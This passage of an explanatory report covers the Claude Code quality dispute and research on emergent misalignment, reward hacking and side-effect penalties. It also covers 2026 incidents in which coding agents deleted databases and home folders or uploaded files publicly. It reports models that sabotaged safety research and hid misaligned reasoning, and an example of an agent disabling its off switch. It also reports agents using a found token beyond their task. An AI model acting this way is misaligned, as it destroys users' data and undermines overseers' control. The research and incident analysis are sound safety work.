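Users were also angry that Anthropic's explanation came seven weeks after the first change. Its earlier replies had emphasised settings that users could adjust themselves, and several people told the company that they felt "gaslit". In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, praised the detail of the postmortem but said that developers had most needed to hear at the time that something was under investigation.

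Some users still had doubts after the repairs. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) claimed that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the script's apparent success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. However, the script was meant to correct five habits at once, so its success is weak evidence about the brevity instructions in particular. Other users complained that Claude Code was handing parts of their work to the cheaper Haiku model, which the postmortem does not discuss.

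Outsiders can check some of what a company says about its models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model directly, and records the probabilities used to choose it. A shift in their average can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Many providers do not disclose these probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the tokens and reports tests of it on 131 public services. Regular checks like these could have tested Anthropic's statement that its API was unaffected in 2026. They could not have found the three faults in Claude Code, because those faults changed what the program sent to the model without changing the model.

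## Narrow training that changes behaviour everywhere

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread to conversations that the reward behind it had never scored. Narrow training can also spread more serious behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure computer code, and the models began to give hostile and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. "Misaligned" here roughly means malicious towards people, or in favour of illegal or unethical acts.

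These laboratory models were never released to the public, but they are relevant to deployed systems because companies often fine-tune chat models for their own purposes. Researchers in a laboratory can also repeat the training with one thing changed, which OpenAI did not report doing for the flattery or the goblins.

### The insecure-code experiment

According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained a security flaw without any warning. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the reply included the sentence "Humans should be enslaved by AI."

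*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48 others. Betley's team had fixed the 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer figure. Even that is not a rate for ordinary use, because many of the questions invite such answers, such as one about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

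The team also trained models on altered versions of the data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the results:

| Request in the training data | Answer in the training data | Hostile answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for code | Insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| Ordinary request for code | Secure code | No |
| Request for insecure code for teaching | Insecure code | No |

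The secure-code model shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. The teaching version is more informative because its answers still contained insecure code and only the user's reason for wanting it had changed. The hostility therefore came from training on code that harmed a user who had not asked for it, rather than from learning to write vulnerable code alone. This shows that the effect of training depended on the relation between the request and the answer, but it doesn't show that the model had bad intentions.

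The result seems to have surprised specialists. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that AI safety experts the team surveyed beforehand failed to predict it. This account is second-hand, and how surprising the experts' failure is depends on how the team worded its questions.

### Where the effect appears and where it doesn't

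Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found it with other kinds of training data (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. Training on any of the eight sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. When they mixed good and bad examples, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while code needed 75% bad examples.

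Results for other models are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one run. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are also very large, with over 200 billion parameters each.

The researchers saved copies of the models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late. After 8 of 40 steps, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task and showed no detectable misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the skill. This supports their title's claim that the models were overtrained, but only for code. When they trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned,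 and stopping early never prevented this while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

Small models can be affected too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight original questions were misaligned. The size threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein found may therefore apply more to insecure code than to the effect in general.

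The form of the data matters as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Across their models and datasets, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a larger difference without any training. Researchers put eight pieces of bad financial or sports advice into the prompt. About a third of the scored answers were misaligned when the advice looked like earlier exchanges with a user, compared with about 1% when the same text appeared as documents.

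Researchers can also mistake a difference in form for a difference in content. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment of GPT-4o. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery in a smaller model after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. This shows that researchers need to check whether length explains a claimed cure, although it does not overturn the GPT-4o result, which came from a different model and different data.

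All these rates come from language models acting as judges. In the usual method, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the result depends on the judge, the cut-offs and the questions. It measures eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can behave quite differently, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

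### Misalignment from cheating on coding tasks

Betley's team chose harmful examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning on coding tasks from production training. In such tasks, a program tests the model's code and rewards the model if the code passes. A model can sometimes get the reward without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can end the program before any test runs.

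As Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that cheating stayed near zero for roughly 50 training steps and then rose sharply. In 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses, the reasoning was misaligned but the final answer looked harmless. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the models behave well in similar conversations, but they still misbehaved when acting as software agents.

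The training was more realistic than fine-tuning on bad code, but not entirely natural, because the researchers gave the models hints about how to cheat. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens once a model cheats than of how often ordinary training leads to cheating.

The remedy that worked best, called inoculation prompting, resembles Betley's teaching version. During training, the researchers added a system prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment did not appear.

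Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose only in runs that learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting prevented the rise. They then tried to instil the same message beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers then approved of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. Evidently, a model's statements about a behaviour are a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will change the model.

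Other teams got different results. Golechha and colleagues, cited by Jose and Stastny, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding problems increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but the model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment.

A good score after a remedy may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies: inoculation prompting, mixing in harmless data, and further fine-tuning on good answers. After any of them, a model could show no misalignment on standard tests but still show it on prompts that resembled the original training data. A developer who tests a repaired model only with general questions could therefore release it still misaligned. The same doubt applies to Betley's teaching version, unless someone has tested it with prompts like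 those in its training data.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

The dataset comparisons show that the bad examples caused the change, but not why it spread so far. To find out, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

As a language model processes each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers called its activations. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret, because each one takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few recognisable parts. As *BLOCK-EM* (2026) explains, it has an encoder, which works out how strongly each part is present, and a decoder, which puts the parts back together. If *h* is the list of activations,

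*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d*ₖ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and *z*ₖ is its strength at that moment. The number of features, *m*, is large, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once. In the autoencoders that Vetter and colleagues used, 50 to 100 features were active at a time out of at least 131,000. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts in which it is strongest.

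Wang and colleagues then worked through three steps:

1. They asked GPT-4o the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and calculated how much the average strength of each feature had changed. Out of 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 that had risen most.
2. They turned each of these up in the original model by replacing *h* with *h* + *αd*ₖ, where *α* sets the size of the push, and looked for misaligned answers.
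3. They turned the most effective ones down in the fine-tuned models, using a negative *α*, and checked whether the misalignment faded.

Ten features passed. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Several others responded to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

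The first step alone would have been weak evidence. Fine-tuning changes thousands of features, and some may rise only because the model now writes nastier text. A feature that detects insults, for example, will be more active in a model that insults people, even if it plays no part in producing the insults. Directly changing a feature tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Vetter and colleagues selected 126 features that had shifted during fine-tuning and looked relevant, but only 25 caused misalignment when turned up, and the size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect.

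They also tested whether steering any feature would produce misaligned answers. In three models, they compared their selected features with 50 random ones from the group that had changed most. With each feature at its most effective setting, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced them 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning.

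These interventions still don't prove that fine-tuning worked through the same features, because changing a feature can stop misalignment that the feature did not cause. In two of Vetter and colleagues' four models, the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove it. Blocking a feature during fine-tuning comes closer to ablating the mechanism, since researchers can see whether misalignment still develops. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Casademunt and colleagues did something similar in two models and reduced the effect about tenfold.

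The method may also give an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the model still scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature had already become more active. They add that this was an easy case, because they knew which behaviour to look for, had questions that brought it out, and were comparing versions separated by a short period of training. Investigators using heat maps struggled to find shortcuts they did not already suspect. Wang and colleagues partly tested their own method in that situation by ignoring the misalignment questions and looking only at activity on the training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but without questions that reveal the misbehaviour, the researchers could not have tested which of those 100 mattered.

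### Looking for the cause in the training data

Another approach is to identify which training examples produced a particular answer. Removing one example and retraining the model would show that example's effect, but doing this for every example would take too much computation. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect without retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that the method calculates what would happen if one example counted very slightly more in training, then uses that to predict the effect of leaving it out.

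Let *L*(*z*) be the model's error on training example *z*, and *L*(*q*) its error on the answer under investigation, *q*. If *n* is the number of training examples, removing *z* changes *L*(*q*) by approximately

(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*L* lists how the error changes as each weight changes. *H* is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights. From right to left, ∇*L*(*z*) is the example's effect on the weights during training, *H*⁻¹ converts the removal of that effect into a change in the weights, and ∇*L*(*q*) converts that change into a change in the error on *q*. If *q* is a hostile reply and the result is positive, removing the example would make that reply less likely.

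For example, suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and predicts *w* for everyone. Its error on an example with true value *y* is ½(*w* − *y*)². If the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, training sets *w* to their mean, 3. For the example 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and *H* is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this example will lower *w* by 3/4, to 2.25. The mean actually falls by 1, to 2. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would be within about 0.1% of the true change.

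The problems are worse for large networks. Their error curves are irregular, and training often stops before reaching the lowest point. The number of entries in *H* is the square of the number of weights, or 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

It is also hard to tell whether training data attribution methods give the right answers. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier tests on large language models did not check whether the high-scoring examples had the property that mattered. If a model recommends robbing a bank to someone who needs money, a method may pick out training texts about money rather than texts about crime. Checking the answers by retraining takes a lot of computation even in small studies. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time for this. *On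 Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose the method that supports a claim they prefer.

Emergent misalignment is hard to trace to individual training examples because no single example causes it. If any 3,000 of 6,000 bad examples would produce the full effect, removing one changes nothing, so each example's influence is near zero even though together they caused all of the misalignment. Removing whole groups of examples, as Wang and colleagues did with their mixtures, is a better way to find the cause.

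Vetter and colleagues used a different data-tracing method to investigate where the persona features came from. They ran a million web documents through the models and noted which activated the harmful features most. Many were about fictional villains, domination or abuse, while others shared only a mocking tone. This evidence is correlational, and the documents came from a public collection because the developers of the four models have not disclosed their training data.

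The researchers then lightly cleaned some of these documents, turned them into answers to invented questions, and fine-tuned models on the results. The models often became incoherent but showed little misalignment. But when Gemma 3 was trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, up to 10.4% of its answers were misaligned. With pairs inspired by random documents, the figure reached only 4.0% at the same learning rate. The content of the documents therefore contributed, but so did the form or the machine-written style. Showing that such documents created the features would require pre-training a model without them, which the team did not have the resources to do.

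### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the training error because it makes bad advice or insecure code more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviours more likely. The steering results support this account, as does *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which identified the relevant part of the model's activity before any harmful fine-tuning and then tested it by intervention, with random directions for comparison.

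Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the effects of earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most, which fits this idea, although these models also had more alignment to lose. But Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The loss of safety training therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

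*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that the training damages the model's self-control, since the original fine-tuned models were also less coherent. Such damage may explain some answers, but Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced a model whose answers were 40% misaligned and 99% coherent. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, turning features up or down removed most of the misalignment without making the answers more coherent, which suggests that misalignment and incoherence are separate problems.

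Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The pattern is less tidy than that figure suggests, because the researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each model. Models instructed to be evil did not, on average, show the same pattern. But the four models they tested varied widely, and in Olmo the instruction produced a correlation of −0.66, about the same as fine-tuning did.

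Earlier work had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed in nearly the same internal direction, which suggested a shared mechanism. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, but found that the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated. Their intervention on the medical model is harder to explain away. Removing the model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. Even similar directions would not show that the same components of the model are at work, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes.

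These results are evidence against a single universal switch for misalignment, but not against the broader idea that fine-tuning teaches a model a character. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features, and a prompt that resembles the training data might bring out the learned character more strongly. A direct test would be to block the persona features while fine-tuning on bad advice, then check whether prompts close to the training data still produce worse answers than distant ones.

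## Agents that damage things they were not asked to touch

A software agent is a program built around a model that runs commands, edits files and calls other companies' services with little supervision. It can cause damage directly, whereas a chat model's bad text usually does no damage until a person acts on it. In 2026 several coding agents deleted live databases or people's personal files while working on something else, and the people involved disagreed about whether to blame the model, its permissions or its users.

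*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the basic problem with an imagined robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward does not depend on the vase. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect. Their term is narrower than the general sense of "side-effect" and covers only harm that an agent does to its surroundings because its objective leaves them out. Better training would not help, because a robot that maximised this reward perfectly would still break the vase.

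Designers could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but it might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest penalising change to the robot's surroundings in general.

### Measuring impact

The general remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward. For an action *a* in a situation *s*,

adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × impact(*s*, *a*)

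where *R* is the ordinary reward and λ is a weight that sets how cautious the agent should be.

This requires a measure of impact. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose one called attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. A broken vase, for example, gets in the way of every goal that involves the vase. The designers choose a set of these auxiliary goals. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the score the agent could reach on that goal if it took action *a* now and then did as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing,

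impact(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) | / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

The division keeps the result from depending on the scale of the scores.

Suppose a coding agent has to get a test program running after a failed login. It can request a new password, which is slow and earns a reward of 0.8, or delete the program's storage and start over, which earns 1. The three auxiliary goals are to produce a sales report, look up an old order and pass a speed test. λ is 0.67, and all the numbers are invented.

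| Action | Reward | Sales report | Old order | Speed test | Impact | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Request a password | 0.8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Delete the storage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.46 |

Adding the penalty makes the agent request a password instead of deleting the storage, without anyone having to specify that deleting data is bad.

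The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble what the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect in one of their tests. They take this as a sign that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to go with its ability to achieve many others. Their tests were small puzzles on a grid, such as reaching a square without pushing a crate into a corner it can't be moved out of, so the result may not carry over to a company's computers.

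### Why the baseline and the weight are hard to choose

The penalty compares the agent's action with a baseline, and each obvious baseline creates a problem. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to resist every later change, including those made by people. An agent managing a shop's database would count each new order as damage.

The designers could instead compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. But Turner and colleagues describe a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that leads to disposal. Under this baseline, the robot might collect its reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have been destroyed without the robot.

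Their own method makes a new comparison between acting and doing nothing at each step, which removes that incentive. It still assumes that doing nothing is safe, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) adds that the agent is not penalized for damage that would also follow from doing nothing. A better baseline for a vehicle might be to keep following the road, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

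A one-step comparison can also miss delayed effects. In another of the puzzles, the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns one point per step, with each point counting 0.996 times as much as the one before. An agent that disables the switch now can collect 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. One that waits a step can still disable it on the next step and collect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore 1, although the real choice is between 250 points and being shut down. The simplest version of the method failed this test. Comparing longer sequences of actions would help, but the agent would then have to predict reliably what each sequence would do.

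A weight λ that works while a harmless solution exists can fail when there is none. In the password example, the agent deletes the storage if λ is below about 0.27 and does nothing if λ is above 16. Values in between work when someone can issue a new password. If nobody can, the agent can only delete the storage or do nothing. At λ = 0.67, deletion scores 0.46 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent deletes the storage. Setting the weight much higher can prevent the agent from finishing its task. In the grid puzzles, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and with it every chance to pursue the auxiliary goals.

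### What deployed coding agents have instead

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limits of the original method: designers must calculate the best possible score on every auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The first limit alone probably keeps the method out of commercial coding agents, which work on computers with files and services that the agents' developers have never seen.

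OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes narrower measures for the model behind its coding agent, Codex. The company had noticed that its models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. To discourage this specific kind of damage, it trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

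The second measure is a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default stops Codex from changing files outside the current project or using the network. The sandbox limits damage regardless of what the model has learned, but users can turn it off and give Codex full access to their computers.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, had data deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage area at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.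 It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, the live data that customers depended on.

The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data.

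Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane says it also broke its written rules, one of which prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git tracks versions of code, so deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Read literally, the rule has the same gap as the robot's reward, because it protects only what its writers thought of. Another rule, against guessing, did apply, but the model could follow it only if it recognised that it was guessing.

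Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. He had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted at all. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but that this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab also admits that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

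Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab says these narrower tokens can restrict a program to a single environment, but he does not say that they limit what it can do there. A token for staging alone should have protected the live data, but one meant for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete that system's volumes.

Railway accepts more of the blame for the deletion itself, and Tom's Hardware reads the company's post as an admission of some culpability. Volumes deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route and to the deletion of backups. The delay reduces the impact of a deletion whatever the agent's objective.

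The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the customer's decision to give an AI agent access to the production system. Crane describes no such decision and says the agent was supposed to be working in staging. But an agent that can read a file containing a powerful token has that token's access, whether or not anyone meant to grant it.

Asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had checked nothing. This "confession" looks like Crane's strongest evidence, and it fits the events. But the model produced it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question and with the outcome already in its context, so it is a plausible explanation rather than a record of what led to the command. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a similar admission from Claude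 Opus 5 in July, after it mistook a production database for a test one. In that case backups saved only part of the data.

### Home folders deleted by Codex

In the same month, users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files while running in Codex. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects several cases. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task, and the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database.

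Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, answered within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) on 16 July, he said the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to set $HOME, which programs use to find the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It would then make "an honest mistake" and delete the personal folder instead. This could happen if the new setting no longer applied when the clean-up command ran.

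The explanation includes both a user's choice and a model's error. It fits Shumer's loss well but Lemos's less well. According to Vaughan, the model ran, without being asked, "destructive integration tests", which check whether parts of a system work together and in this case wiped data. Deleting a personal folder by mistake would not obviously destroy a production database, unless the database was stored there. Sottiaux had said "most commonly", so the explanation allows for other causes.

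Vaughan stresses that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode. That is almost to be expected, because the sandbox exists to stop Codex from changing files elsewhere on the computer. It shows that full access was necessary, but not whether this model was unusually prone to deleting files. In a statement quoted in it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, Lemos said that no other model had ever done this to him. Suppose that in every 100,000 full-access sessions an older model deleted a personal folder once and GPT-5.6 did so 20 times, while neither ever did so in a sandbox. OpenAI would then be right that all the deletions involved full access, and Lemos could still correctly call the new model much more dangerous. OpenAI has the session counts needed for this comparison, but Sottiaux's statement mentioned only "a handful of reports".

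An anonymous blog, 0dev, says that OpenAI later told Codex not to reuse system settings such as $HOME, strengthened its automatic checks on deletion commands and gave the model more training against destructive behaviour. If so, the company treated the model's behaviour as part of the problem.

### Model error or operator error

The two cases look alike when the model's choice, its permissions and its instructions are set side by side.

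| | PocketOS, April 2026 | Codex deletions, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | Used a token from an unrelated file to delete a volume without checking what it held | Deleted the wrong folder; in Lemos's case, ran destructive tests |
| Permissions | A token for the whole account, and a deletion route with no delay | Full access, without a sandbox or automatic review |
| Instructions | A routine task in staging, with rules against guessing and destructive git commands | A clean-up in Shumer's case; no request for destructive tests in Lemos's, according to Vaughan |
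| Who blames whom | Founder blames Cursor and Railway; Railway points to the token and its own old deletion route | OpenAI points to full access and a model error; Lemos calls the model unsafe |

PocketOS's loss had at least four technical causes, if a technical cause is a factor whose removal would have prevented the effect. Any one of these changes would have been enough to prevent the loss: the agent asking before it deleted anything, the token being kept elsewhere, the token covering only staging, or Railway delaying the deletion. There is therefore no single technical answer to whether the model or the operator caused the loss, and each party can truthfully point to a cause that belongs to someone else.

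Removing some of these causes would prevent more future incidents than removing others. Moving the token protects one company from a single mistake, while the delay protects all of Railway's customers, including from faulty scripts and tired engineers. A model that reliably asked first would help wherever people used it, but developers can't yet promise that. Crane similarly concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice and that the hosting service has to enforce the limits. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument is sound, because the token worked regardless of the agent's rules.

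### Records that would settle the disputes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose investigating such cases with a method adapted from the study of human error in fields like aviation. They sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. They note that this last label describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

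Outsiders easily mistake faults in the scaffolding for faults in the model. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent deleted files after a user had told it to run nothing. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the program enforced its planning mode, which is meant to restrict the agent to reading. If the program failed to block a forbidden command, changing the model alone would not fix that fault.

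To tell the groups apart, investigators need complete logs of each component's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools, including how the agent got access and what state the tool was in before and after. The table applies this list to the two cases.

| Disputed point | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| Did PocketOS's agent have any sign that the volume held live data? | Everything the model received before the deletion, including Railway's responses |
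| Did the agent consider asking first? | The reasoning it wrote before the command |
| Could Crane have known what the token allowed? | The token's settings, and a copy of the page as it looked when he created it |
| Did the $HOME mistake destroy Lemos's database? | The commands Codex ran, the value of $HOME at each step, and the database's own log |
| Was GPT-5.6 more destructive than earlier models? | Full-access sessions and deletions for each model |

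The reasoning record is better evidence than a confession because the model wrote it before the damage, but Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced an action. A stronger test is to recreate the situation with the same model version, settings, files and instructions, run the agent many times on copies of the data, then change one thing and repeat the runs. If the agent deleted the volume about equally often with a clearer rule, the wording of the rule mattered little. If it stopped deleting the volume when staging and production had different labels, missing information was a cause.

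These records are scattered among the user, the maker of the coding tool, the model's developer and the hosting company, and they may not last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI stored nothing. Those limits protect privacy, but a dispute over liability can easily last longer than a month. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep full logs for an initial period, and keep them longer if somebody needs to investigate.

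Public incident databases rarely contain these details, because they rely mostly on news reports. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". It does not mention the token or the missing delay, so a reader who relied on it would learn only about the model's part in the deletion.

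### Publishing before the cause is known

CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers six reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. One of the incidents again involved both a model's choice and its surroundings. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, several agents preparing a spreadsheet together could not open one another's files, so they put the workbook on a public file-sharing service for each other to download.

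OpenAI said that a faulty file set-up had contributed to the upload. It repaired the set-up, which removed the reason for this particular upload, and later turned off live internet access during training, which also prevents uploads that other obstacles might prompt. The case also shows a gap in impact penalties. Putting a copy of a file on a public website does not reduce the agent's ability to pursue other goals, so attainable utility preservation might assign it almost no impact unless an auxiliary goal depended on keeping the file private.

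With the reports, OpenAI introduced a policy of disclosing incidents even when it has not fully established the cause or the remedy. Any employee can report a case, and safety staff decide how urgently to investigate. The company aims to publish within about six working days if a case is ready and about twelve if it needs a limited technical investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, may take longer. OpenAI described the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the most severe incident of this kind it had found in its own models.

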